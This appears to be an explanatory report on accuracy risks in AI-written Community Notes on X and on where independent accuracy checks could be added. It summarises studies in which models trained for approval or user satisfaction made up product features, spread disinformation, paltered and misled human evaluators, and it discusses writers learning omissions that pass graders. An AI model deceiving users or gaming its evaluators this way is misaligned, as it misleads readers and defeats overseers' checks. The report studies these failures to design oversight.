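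Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The persuasive models packed their replies with factual claims, and the extra claims were less reliable. An AI note writer has little room for extra claims in 280 characters.

The goal also differed, because each model had to move one person towards a chosen position, while a note must satisfy people who disagree. Still, the experiment shows that choosing text by its effect on an audience can reduce accuracy even when the errors themselves bring no advantage. Accuracy also depends on how developers use the feedback. Training the same Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, without a significant gain in persuasion.

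### Training to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models on the preferences of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people who compared two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In the variant shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new texts against the source material.

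| Problem found | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell on the same task. In campaign statements, disinformation rose with both models, but only by about 1.3 to 1.5 statements in every 100. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

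A text needed only a majority of the simulated audience, so it could win without any support from the other side. Training also made campaign statements more populist, with lines about the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The bridging algorithm would give a low score to a note written like that.

Requiring cross-partisan approval might not catch an invented detail. In one of El and Zou's examples, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and a trained model's post put the number at 80. Neither American party has a reason to object to this, so both might approve a note with the wrong number unless someone opened the source. Invented details like this are the part of El and Zou's results that applies best to fact-checking, though they are less serious than a wrong verdict on a post.

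### Training for satisfied users

The largest effects come from a shopping task. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant built on a small Llama 3 model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. Customers could see only a product's price, while the assistant might also know its features.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
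|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model had learned to give customers good news largely regardless of the facts. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate which statements the model treated as true. Those judgments deteriorated less than its honesty did, so the training seems to have changed mainly what the model claimed.

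Liang and colleagues also found more paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. In one of their examples, an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. This finding is the closest experimental evidence that omissions in notes are dangerous.

The effect is probably not the same size for fact-check notes. A customer who saw only the price could not tell when the assistant was lying, but a rater can open a note's links, and some raters want to find a mistake. Those checks are better at catching an invented feature than a missing risk. The models tested were also small and are now old.

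A better-known experiment by Wen and colleagues deserves less weight than it once did. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each result. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although correctness barely changed. In one version of the task, people accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 41.0% before training.

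Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of these findings. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original numbers are no longer good evidence of how large the problem is, though one failed rerun does not refute the other experiments.

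### Do raters reward better evidence?

If raters reliably favoured well-supported notes, training on their votes would push an AI writer towards the truth. Some evidence suggests they do. Solovev and Pröllochs analysed 41,128 notes from October 2022 to June 2023 and found that the odds of a helpful rating were 2.70 times as high for notes that linked to an outside source. If 30% of raters called an unsourced note helpful, for example, about 54% would call a similar note with a source helpful. Notes that linked to highly biased websites were rated less helpful, whichever side the website favoured.

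An AI writer rewarded for approval therefore has a reason to cite neutral sources, which should usually help accuracy too. But the researchers looked at whether a note had a link and how biased the website was, not at whether the page supported the note. Wu and colleagues later found many approved health notes whose links did not support them. AI writers also include links almost every time, because X's entry tests require it, so having one barely sets their notes apart. Even a note that cites an excellent source can correct only a narrow point.

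Revisions of the notes that Grok writes with contributors provide more direct but noisier evidence. Scores rose more after challenges to a note's claims, but *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* found no significant extra gain when Grok accepted criticism of a source or a request for more context. Both estimates were positive, and the sample was so small that the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, a writer would repair an omission by adding context, and there is no clear sign that raters reward this.

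### Does vagueness win over both sides?

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested policy statements and found little support for the common assumption that vague wording helps opponents agree because each side can read it in its own way. If this assumption is true, an AI writer might learn to be vague.

They counted a statement as ambiguous if people disagreed about what it would allow. Language models invented test cases and played the stakeholders who judged them. If $\bar{x}$ is the average judgment that the statement allows a case, from 0 to 1, its ambiguity in that case is

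$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

This is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when opinion is evenly split. A 90–10 split gives 0.36. The statement's score is the average over all the cases.

The researchers compared these scores with votes in four public consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Voters in each consultation formed two opinion groups. The researchers measured shared support as the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, so a statement could do well only if both groups liked it. More ambiguous statements did not reliably get more shared support in any of the four consultations.

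They also looked at a British experiment in which an AI system drafted statements to help small groups find common ground. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the number who disagreed changed little.

The same pattern would lower a Community Note's score. Suppose a blunt note has an average green rating of 0.9 and an average orange rating of 0.2, and vaguer wording lowers the green average to 0.7 without changing the orange one. The midpoint of the two averages would fall from 0.55 to 0.45.

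This result may not carry over fully to notes, because notes make factual claims and policy statements propose what a government should do. The study is also correlational, and nobody had trained a model to make these statements as ambiguous and popular as possible. The simulated stakeholders were an imperfect substitute for people. In the one comparison with human judgments, on 20 university speech policies, simulated and human ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of 0.48.

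A misleading note can also be specific, such as one stating that the state mailed 3,000 ballots, not 50,000. The study is therefore a reason to worry less about false balance and bland wording, but it has little bearing on omissions and narrow corrections.

### The missing experiment

To test this directly, researchers would train one version of an AI writer on approval from both sides and leave another without that training. Both would write about the same posts, and graders who had not seen the ratings would judge the notes. No published study appears to have done this.

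The Community Writer comes closest to testing this in practice, because only one of its two drafting models, CN Grok, had extra training on what people found helpful. But Miller and colleagues did not grade accuracy, so either better research or more skilful omissions could explain the results.

The system may already have generated some of the data for a fairer comparison. When notes from both models passed its filters, it submitted the one from CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts, it could also submit the note from the other model, Grok 4.20. Graders could compare these pairs to see whether the model trained on approval left out decisive facts more often. The comparison would be imperfect because the two models had different prompts and both notes had already passed filters that select for approval.

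The graders would also need a better standard than the existing automated tests provide. Wu and colleagues compared each note with passages from the pages it cited, so their test could not detect that a note had left out a decisive fact if none of those pages mentioned it. Singh and colleagues' automated judge could give an AI note full marks for completeness even if it left out the same unwelcome fact as the human reference note. To catch such omissions, graders would have to research the post and list the facts that decide its main claim before reading either note.

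## Where could an independent accuracy check be added?

An accuracy check is any test of a note whose result does not depend on raters' approval. A developer could build one into the reward that trains an AI writer, or run one on every draft before submission. X could add one while people are rating a note, between approval and display, or after readers have seen it. A check at any of these points can stop or expose inaccurate notes, but X would have to change its scoring to show accurate notes that raters have rejected.

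### In the training reward

The basic reward that Li and colleagues proposed is a note's predicted helpfulness score, $H$. A developer who also has an accuracy grade, $A$, on a scale from 0 to 1 could add the two together:

$$R = H + wA$$

The weight $w$ works like an exchange rate. If it is 0.5, a note that loses 0.2 of its accuracy breaks even by gaining 0.1 in predicted helpfulness, so the writer can still trade truth for approval. A gate rules out that trade by counting approval only above an accuracy threshold, here 0.9:

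$$R=\begin{cases}H & \text{if } A\ge 0.9\\-1 & \text{if } A<0.9\end{cases}$$

The table applies both rewards to three of the earlier notes about dead voters' ballots, using invented grades. The narrow correction says only that the state mailed 3,000 ballots, not 50,000.

| Draft | Predicted helpfulness | Accuracy grade | Sum, weight 0.2 | Sum, weight 0.5 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and complete | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
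| Omits the decisive fact | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.70 | −1 |
| Narrow correction | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.90 | −1 |

The narrow correction gets the highest reward with either weight. A weight of 1 would rank the blunt note above these two rivals, but a draft with an accuracy of 0.6 and a predicted score of 0.8 would still rank higher, at 1.40 to 1.35. With the gate, only the blunt note gets a positive reward. That note's score is still too low for display, so the writer can do better only by finding a complete correction that more orange raters will accept, perhaps one that cites an official they trust.

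The penalty for failing the accuracy check determines how cautious the writer becomes. If not writing a note scores zero, a note with a predicted score of 0.35 is worth writing only when its chance of failing is below about 26%. A harsher penalty would lead to fewer errors but also fewer notes, especially on breaking news.

A gate can also be hard to learn from. Improving a writer's accuracy score from 0.3 to 0.8 doesn't increase its reward if the score is still below the threshold, so a developer might have to start with a low threshold and raise it gradually. Going from 0.91 to 1 doesn't increase the reward either, so the writer's notes may cluster just above the threshold, where a small grading mistake lets a bad one through.

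Both rewards depend on the quality of the grade. A grader that checked each sentence separately would find nothing false in the narrow correction and give it full marks. The gate would then give it a reward of 0.70, twice the blunt note's.

### Why the evaluation needs a different grader

Training pushes the writer toward notes that the grader passes, including inaccurate ones that it passes by mistake. In the earlier example, the share of a writer's drafts with omissions rose from 10% to 97%. A training grader that never detects omissions would report perfect accuracy throughout, so anyone evaluating the writer needs a second grader that can detect the errors the first one misses.

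Using another company's model to check accuracy may not make the check independent. Two graders that each miss 10% of inaccurate notes will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% if they tend to miss the same notes. Any two models that read the same short passage from a cited page will both miss a fact that appears only outside that passage.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as an automated judge, although it had written some of the notes it graded. They also had three human annotators compare 100 pairs of anonymised notes, each with one AI note and one human note. The annotators preferred the AI note in 87% of pairs when OpenAI's o3 had written it and in 77% when GPT-4.1 had. The gap was smaller in the automated evaluation, where 81.2% of o3's notes and 79.2% of GPT-4.1's passed all the tests. GPT-4.1 may have scored its own notes slightly too high, but the annotators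 also considered neutrality and helpfulness, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

Even a separate grader loses its value if a developer tests 50 versions of a writer on it and keeps the one with the best result, because this also optimises for the grader's mistakes. The safest arrangement is probably to use automated graders during development and keep a human panel for occasional tests on new posts.

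### Before submission

X already checks the accuracy of the joint notes that Grok drafts for contributors to improve. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, filters reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or receive a low accuracy estimate from a language model. When a draft fails, the system tries again up to ten times.

Retries can weaken an accuracy check. If every draft about a difficult post contains an error, and the check catches 90% of such drafts, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will pass. The risk is much smaller if the model is often right. If half of the drafts are accurate, and the check passes 95% of those while still catching 90% of the others, the first draft to pass will be accurate about 90% of the time.

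The study describes this gate but does not measure how often its verdicts are correct. Grok's misleading draft on the Los Angeles ballot count presumably passed the gate, since checking it against the cited sources would have found no error.

Wu and colleagues' sequence of tests could also run before submission. A note must cite relevant evidence ($R$), represent it correctly ($C$) and be helpful ($H$), in that order. The share of notes that pass all three is

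$$P(R,C,H)=P(R)\times P(C\mid R)\times P(H\mid R,C)$$

For the approved notes in their sample, the three factors were 0.893, 0.843 and 0.973, which multiply to about 0.73.

Stopping at the first failure provides the protection, because a high helpfulness grade then cannot make up for a distorted source. The formula alone provides none, since it is true of any three events in any order.

This sequence can approve a note that faithfully summarizes a poor source. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare the sources chosen by their o3 system with those chosen by human contributors. It rated the AI's sources better in 65.9% of cases and the humans' in 22.5%. Two experts reviewed 100 cases in which the human sources were better. In some, the AI had missed the post's main claim, and in others it had chosen a weaker source. On a post that misrepresented a study of vaccines and excess deaths, a person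 had linked to the original article in the medical journal *BMJ*, while the AI had linked to a press release.

A stricter checker would research the post before looking at the note or its links. That could expose a weak source or a missing fact, but it costs more and takes longer. Soon after an event, the checker may also find no more than the writer did.

X could require an independent accuracy check for all AI writers. The interface that Miller and colleagues describe already lets builders test a draft with the ClaimOpinion score before submitting it, and an accuracy grade would be simple to add there. However, a builder with unlimited attempts could generate 100 inaccurate drafts and submit one that passed, since a checker that catches 90% of errors would almost certainly miss at least one of them. X would have to limit the number of attempts or run the test only on the final note.

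Checking before submission saves raters' time and keeps inaccurate drafts out of public view. But it also hides the checker's mistakes, because nobody outside sees the accurate drafts it rejects. Mahadevan reduces this problem by publishing each step his bot takes, including where posts drop out. A check built into the interface for AI writers would also miss notes that people write.

### During rating

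AI systems could help raters find errors without making the decision for them. Li and colleagues suggest a debate in which one system attacks the note and another defends it. The critic looks for misrepresented sources, contrary evidence and faulty logic, and the rater judges the exchange. AI safety researchers call this approach scalable oversight, meaning structured help that lets people supervise systems faster or more persuasive than they are.

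For the omission draft about dead voters' ballots, the critic would point out that only 12 ballots came back. In the earlier example, the draft lost its advantage once about 21% of raters in each camp noticed the omission and voted "not helpful". A short critique might well get that many raters to do so, because they would no longer have to find the missing fact themselves. The critique would help less if orange raters were pleased to see the fact left out.

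The critic can also be wrong, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and raters may trust it too much. Wu and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output because it sounds authoritative. They suggest requiring people to inspect specific passages of evidence before approving AI-written notes. This might also help here, but it would slow rating, and many notes already fail for lack of ratings.

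Showing everyone the same AI critique could lead both camps to the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be much weaker evidence of accuracy.

X could limit this risk by showing the critique to a random half of raters and scoring the notes separately for each group. If the critique changes the result, someone can check whether the critique was right. This would also test whether such critiques improve accuracy, if an independent grader judged the notes.

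### Notes with planted errors

Researchers could also test how well raters check notes by giving them notes with known errors. They would take an accurate note, make one change and show the two versions to different raters. The change could be to alter a number, replace the link with one to a page that does not support the claim, or delete the decisive fact.

The original version is needed for comparison because people reject notes for many reasons. Suppose 30% of raters vote "not helpful" on the original and 55% on the altered version. The error then accounts for the 25-point difference, and it would have put off about 36% (25 out of 70) of the raters who did not reject the original. With 200 raters for each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about nine points.

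Comparing which errors each camp catches would be even more informative. If orange raters catch errors that favor green, and vice versa, requiring approval from both sides is working as intended. If neither camp notices a dead link or a missing fact, more ratings from the same kinds of people will not help. The experiment would therefore measure the errors that both camps miss, which the bridging algorithm cannot remove.

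Running it on X would be risky. A planted note might win approval, so X would have to block it from display and keep its ratings from affecting anyone's standing as a contributor. Even a note that never wins approval can do harm if screenshots of it spread, as Columbia Journalism Review reported happened with the false AI note about the Boston protest. X also publishes all contributions daily, according to its *Introduction* to the programme, so contributors could find the planted notes in the data.

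Having volunteers rate notes on a private copy of the rating page, knowing that some contain errors, would avoid most of these problems. But people who expect errors probably look harder for them, so the results would show how well raters can check notes rather than how well they usually do.

### Between approval and display

X already holds newly approved notes for at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in. An automated accuracy check could run during that time without adding delay, and it could cover notes written by people as well as AI.

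Suppose raters approve 1,000 notes, of which 5% are wrong. A checker catches 90% of wrong notes and clears 95% of right ones. It blocks 45 of the 50 wrong notes, but also about 48 of the 950 right ones. The share of displayed notes that are accurate rises from 95% to 99.4%, but slightly more than half of the blocked notes are accurate.

The result depends heavily on the share of approved notes that are wrong before the check. The next table keeps the same checker and changes only that share.

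| Wrong notes among the 1,000 | Wrong notes blocked | Right notes blocked | Precision without check | Precision with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 9 | About 50 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | About 48 | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 40 | 80.0% | 97.4% |

If 1% of approved notes are wrong, the checker hides more than five right notes for each wrong one it stops. That would be hard to justify unless a displayed error does far more damage than a missing correction. If 20% are wrong, the same checker looks excellent. Nobody has graded a random sample of approved notes across all topics, so X would be deciding whether to add the checker without knowing the actual error rate.

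The assumed 90% catch rate is also generous. A wrong note that reaches this stage has already passed the writer's filters and gained approval from both political camps, so it is probably harder to detect than an ordinary wrong note. If the writer was trained against a similar checker, the remaining errors may be exactly the ones the checker cannot detect. With a 60% catch rate, the checker would block 30 wrong notes and about 48 right ones.

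X could reduce the damage by sending notes that fail the automated check to a second reviewer. In the 5% example, the checker would flag about 93 of the 1,000 notes, which is a manageable number. If the second reviewer were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the two checks together would block about 40 wrong notes and only two right ones. Notes that pass the first check would not have to wait, but a person may need hours to review a contested claim, and by then much of the sharing is over.

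An independent check could look for errors in notes on uncontroversial topics. In the interview, Baxter and the other designers describe bridging as almost better suited to polarised topics. When everyone agrees on a topic, Baxter says, people may call a note helpful even if its source is not quite as good. A nutrition note that scores highly with all camps could therefore deserve a closer look. But selective omissions are most tempting on elections and vaccines, so a checker that looked only at uncontroversial notes would miss those.

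### After display

Raters can remove a bad note after it appears, but not always quickly. Poynter (2023) reports that contributors voted down one note based on faulty data only after it had been up for several days and had reportedly been seen by millions of people. X's joint notes have another safeguard. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* reports that the system seldom replaces an approved version, but applies a lower threshold for doing so if it finds the note inaccurate.

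A regular audit would show how common such errors are. Auditors would draw a random sample of all the notes X had displayed and research each one without seeing its ratings. The sample should include notes that later disappeared, because readers saw those too.

To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, the auditors need roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

notes. For an error rate of 3% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives

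$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.03\times0.97}{0.01^2}\approx1{,}118$$

About 1,100 notes would therefore be enough to distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 1% or 5%. A sample of 205 notes, the size CIDRAP reports for the *JAMA* study of COVID-19 vaccine notes, has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points at a 3% error rate.

The work is large but feasible. In the four weeks that Miller and colleagues measured in June 2026, about 3,600 posts had approved notes from the Community Writer. Because a sample would cover a large part of this limited set, auditors would need fewer notes, about 860. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% error rate for AI notes and a 3% rate for human ones, they would need more, about 1,500 of each. A reliable error rate for AI notes on elections would need its own sample.

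A larger sample does not correct the auditors' mistakes. Suppose the true error rate is 3%, and auditors catch 90% of wrong notes but wrongly fault 2% of right ones. They will report an error rate of 4.6%, however many notes they read. The *JAMA* graders initially disagreed on only 4% of notes, but even that is more than the error rate this audit is meant to measure. At least two people should grade each note, and the published results should list disputed notes separately.

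Audits can also change what writers do. X could lower an AI writer's hit rate for each note that auditors find inaccurate. If auditors check one approved note in 20, each error they find would have to cancel out 20 approvals so that inaccurate notes bring the writer no benefit on average. With a smaller penalty, a writer could still benefit from inaccurate notes that win approval, because auditors would check few of them.

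### X's existing review by professionals

The company has had professionals assess notes since the pilot. In 2022, Twitter's *Building a better Birdwatch* described a collaboration with two news agencies, the Associated Press and Reuters, to help its teams judge the quality of the information that contributors were elevating. An old documentation page, Twitter's *Challenges*, also mentions procedures for detecting when the quality of contributions falls below certain thresholds, but does not give the thresholds.

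This kind of review monitors the system but does not change the status of individual notes. X leaves that to contributors and says it does not write, rate or moderate notes unless they break its rules. A professional who found a false note could alert the team, but raters would still decide whether the note stayed up.

X reports in one sentence that professional reviewers rated most of the pilot's notes highly for accuracy, and that it was "rare to find a note that reviewers agree is inaccurate". The sentence includes no error rate or sample size. Requiring reviewers to agree also lowers the number of notes counted as inaccurate. If two reviewers each recognise 80% of inaccurate notes, and their mistakes are independent, they will both recognise only 64%.

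Twitter gave more detail about its surveys of the public, reporting between 3,000 and more than 19,000 participants per survey and no statistically significant difference between party supporters in how informative they found notes on average. Those figures concern persuasion and usefulness. Only the sentence about professional reviewers addresses accuracy, and it describes notes written before X allowed AI writers.

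X could make this review much more useful by publishing how many notes were graded, how it chose them, and separate results for AI and human notes. Outsiders could then use this internal review as an audit, without reviewers gaining any power over what appears on the site.

### Correct notes that raters reject

These checks can only remove or correct existing notes. For the Los Angeles ballot count, a perfect checker would have confirmed that 51 notes rightly rejected the rumour, but X still would not have shown any of them.

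Collecting more ratings helps in some cases. Twitter described asking for ratings from contributors likely to have a different viewpoint, which can help a note that too few of them have seen. X has also tested an experimental scoring model, the Gaussian Model, meant to surface many more helpful notes. But no formula that uses only ratings can distinguish an accurate note from an inaccurate one if raters rate them the same way.

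The tags contain a little more information. Miller and colleagues mention tags for insufficient sourcing and missing key points, among others. X could give less weight to a "not helpful" vote from someone who identifies no fault in the note's facts or sources. This might allow X to show some accurate notes that one side merely dislikes. But raters would soon learn to tick "Incorrect information" on notes they dislike, which would make the tag less informative.

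A more promising change would be to lower the approval threshold for notes that pass an independent accuracy check. Suppose 100 notes score between 0.30 and 0.40, just below the present threshold, and 85 of them are accurate. Showing all 100 would give readers 15 wrong notes. If X showed only the notes that passed the checker from the blocking example, readers would see about 81 accurate notes and one or two wrong ones. The blunt note about dead voters' ballots, which scored 0.35, would probably be one of the notes shown.

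This change is larger than it looks, because in the earlier example with a baseline of 0.2, a note that every green rater likes and every orange rater rejects scores about 0.3. With a threshold of 0.3, X would nearly have given up requiring approval from both sides, and would rely mostly on the limit on a note's political lean and the accuracy check to screen notes. A threshold of 0.35 would be more cautious but would recover fewer notes.

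In a passage from their paper quoted in *Community Notes by X*, the designers justified strict scoring by citing the "risks to our community and reputation" from making low-quality notes more visible. An accuracy check would reduce the risk of showing false notes, which weakens that argument for a high threshold. The check does not address the designers' other objection, that a true note may inform few people on a side that considers it unfair. Baxter and colleagues suggest that someone could write a better note in such cases, but contributors and AI writers had already tried 51 times on the ballot rumour.

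## Who could check accuracy without losing the trust of either side?

A good accuracy checker would be able to tell whether a note is accurate, make different mistakes from the people and models that produced it, and be acceptable to both political camps. Subject experts and politically mixed panels come closest. Language models are the fastest and cheapest option, but people accept them least.

Distrust of professional fact-checkers is part of why platforms leave these decisions to users. In 2019 most Republicans thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side, while Americans as a whole were split, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor one side*. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of "too much censorship", as Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025)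 recount in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. X could face the same complaint if it let a checker block notes that both camps had approved.

### What people will accept

Martel and colleagues surveyed 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023. Each participant rated 20 imaginary panels that would decide whether to label online content "harmfully misleading". The researchers varied who sat on each panel, how large it was, whether lay members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether members discussed each case.

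Participants had to imagine that they disagreed with the panel's decision, so the survey is particularly relevant to a veto, which would matter most to people who wanted the blocked note to appear. The table gives average legitimacy ratings on a seven-point scale, and the averages in some rows are calculated from the researchers' model.

| Who decides | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three subject experts, after discussion | 4.33 |
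| 30 tested laypeople, nationally representative, after discussion | 4.21 |
| Three subject experts | 4.17 |
| 30 tested laypeople, politically balanced, after discussion | 4.15 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Three untested laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| Three untested users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

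Republicans rated expert panels lower than Democrats did, but higher than small, untested lay panels. They preferred the best lay panels to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts and independents rated the two about equally. Republicans do distrust fact-checkers, but that does not mean they would rather leave decisions to just any group of users.

A smaller survey from January 2025 also found more support for fact-checkers than their reputation suggests. In Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025), 63% of 1,003 adults, including 55% of Republicans, found it acceptable for platforms to rely on independent fact-checkers for unverified health claims, compared with 48% for community notes. Few people objected to either fact-checkers (16%) or notes (19%), and a third had no view on notes, so much of the gap may come from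 unfamiliarity with notes.

Both surveys asked about hypothetical decisions. A real ruling on a vaccine or an election could provoke far more anger, especially if people see it as part of a pattern.

### Professional fact-checkers

Community Notes already depends partly on fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* found links to fact-checkers' work in at least 5% of English-language notes that addressed misleading posts. The share was 7% for approved notes and 1% for notes rated not helpful. If those shares held for all the notes with a verdict in the study's original data, 95% of the notes that cited a fact-checker would have been approved, compared with 73% overall.

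This success may come from the choice of claims rather than the links. Fact-checkers pick prominent claims they can test, so notes citing them may deal with clearer falsehoods. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that most American notes citing a fact-check fail to win approval.

Raters disagree about these sources too. When a note cited fact-checkers, raters were more likely to praise its sourcing, but also more likely to tag its sources as missing or unreliable. The distrust seen in the surveys therefore probably also affects votes on notes.

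Fact-checkers are trained for this work, but there are too few of them to check every note. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told Meta's Oversight Board that on any given day there are more than 200,000 potential claims it could check. Its AI tools reduce these to about 30, and it picks the ones most likely to cause harm. Fact-checkers could audit about 1,100 notes much more easily than they could review every note before it is displayed.

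They also wouldn't be fully independent of the notes, because human and AI writers cite their articles. An organisation might have to grade a note based on its own work. X could avoid this by sending the note to a different organisation.

People who distrust fact-checkers may still learn from them. Martel's *Essays on Content Moderation Interventions for Addressing Online Misinformation* analysed 21 experiments on warning labels from fact-checkers. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites related work showing that fact-checks influence even people who distrust their source. Someone can believe a correction and still object to giving its author power over what appears on X.

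### Language models

A model could check every note within minutes, but models from 2025 did not reliably agree with professional fact-checkers. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on X. On a sample of 100 posts, the Grok account agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's account 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

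Disagreement among the fact-checkers limits how well any model could score on this test. Versions of Grok that developers access directly did better than the public account, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. With only 100 posts, though, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. In the larger sample that Wack and Warren cite, Grok's public account also came close to the fact-checkers. Newer models are more capable, so these results probably understate what a current model could do.

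News events are harder for a model to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a conflict full of recycled footage and AI-generated videos of strikes. Indicator advises against trusting Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving news or images of war, but says its assessments may be more right than wrong at scale and may improve over time. A model would therefore be better at auditing notes a few weeks later than at blocking them in the first half hour.

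Using Grok as the judge would also risk repeating the writer's mistakes, because versions of Grok already write the Community Writer's drafts and predict whether raters will find them helpful. If Grok misidentifies a building in a video, a second Grok model may make the same mistake and pass the note. A different prompt for the judge would not necessarily help, because the error could come from Grok's training or from a search result that both models use.

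A model from another company would probably catch more of these errors. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both assessed. In 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false. X could send such cases to people, although approved notes might produce fewer of them than the disputed posts in this sample did.

Acceptance is a bigger obstacle. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey of 1,036 American adults, only 9% said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if an AI bot had verified it. Impartiality may not be enough to win acceptance. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022), participants considered algorithms the most impartial process but expert panels more legitimate, according to Stanford HAI.

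People do use AI to check facts, as the number of requests to Grok shows, but they can ignore an answer they requested and cannot ignore a veto. The brand also matters. When Renault and colleagues told participants which model had written a fact-check, responses divided along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

### Subject experts

Experts are the strongest candidates on technical subjects. In the *JAMA* study of vaccine notes, graders working with a physician and a virologist rarely disagreed about accuracy. Participants in Martel and colleagues' study also gave subject experts the highest legitimacy scores.

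In the 2026 AP-NORC survey, 49% of people said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it, down from 63% in 2020. The share was 17% for the media, 11% if most people thought the information true, and 60% if it was "based in data". The last figure suggests that experts should publish the evidence behind a ruling instead of relying on their titles.

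X would need many expert panels, because expertise in one subject does not carry over to another. A virologist, for example, can't say where someone filmed an explosion. Even then, the best person for an urgent case might not be available.

County election staff know the most about a ballot count, but people who suspect fraud may think the staff are covering it up. Trust in official bodies can also change with the party in power. AP-NORC found that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information about the government fell from 72% in 2024 to 41% in 2026, while the Republican share rose from 26% to 49%. A government agency is therefore a poor choice of permanent judge, though its records may be the best evidence.

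### Politically mixed panels

Unlike Community Notes raters, members of a mixed panel would not choose which notes to judge, and they could research the post before seeing anyone's ratings. They would also judge whether the note was accurate instead of whether it was helpful.

Resnick and colleagues' experiment suggests that such panels can be competent, since about 15 lay raters who searched for evidence did as well as three journalists. But the raters were not typical members of the public, since only 28% of the people assigned to the research task passed the qualifying stage, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read the articles. The researchers acknowledge that this selection may have contributed to the result.

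Collecting all 54 ratings of an article in the research condition also took a median of more than 18 hours. A smaller panel on call could work faster, but probably not within the 30 minutes that X holds newly approved notes.

Mixed panels have the best chance of being accepted by both parties if they are large and their members have passed a test. Martel and colleagues found no further gain in legitimacy from increasing a panel from 30 members to 3,000. Discussion also made most panels more acceptable, but it can spread one member's mistakes to the rest. Panel members could record a private judgment first, then discuss the note and vote again. X could publish both results so that readers could see whether discussion had corrected the group or only made its members agree more.

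A mixed panel can still share a false belief. Experts could reduce this risk by listing the facts that decide a post's main claim, with links, before the panel judges whether the note represents those facts fairly. But the panel would then depend on the experts' list, so panel members should be free to add evidence.

### Who should have the final word?

X answers that "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X". Miller and colleagues call human contributors the system's "ultimate authority". On this view, AI can write any number of notes because people still decide which ones appear. This is a good argument against letting Grok publish its own corrections.

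However, raters have less control than the principle suggests. X sets the scoring rule, and the Community Writer discards most of its drafts before any rater sees them. Checking drafts for accuracy at that stage would add another reason to discard them, without overruling any votes.

Meta asked the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its content decisions, which countries to leave out when expanding notes beyond the United States. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Board wrote that such programmes assume that a diverse group will rate in good faith and that "consensus signals can reliably approximate accuracy". It said this assumption may not hold where organised networks can control many accounts, and recommended that Meta for now leave out countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks.

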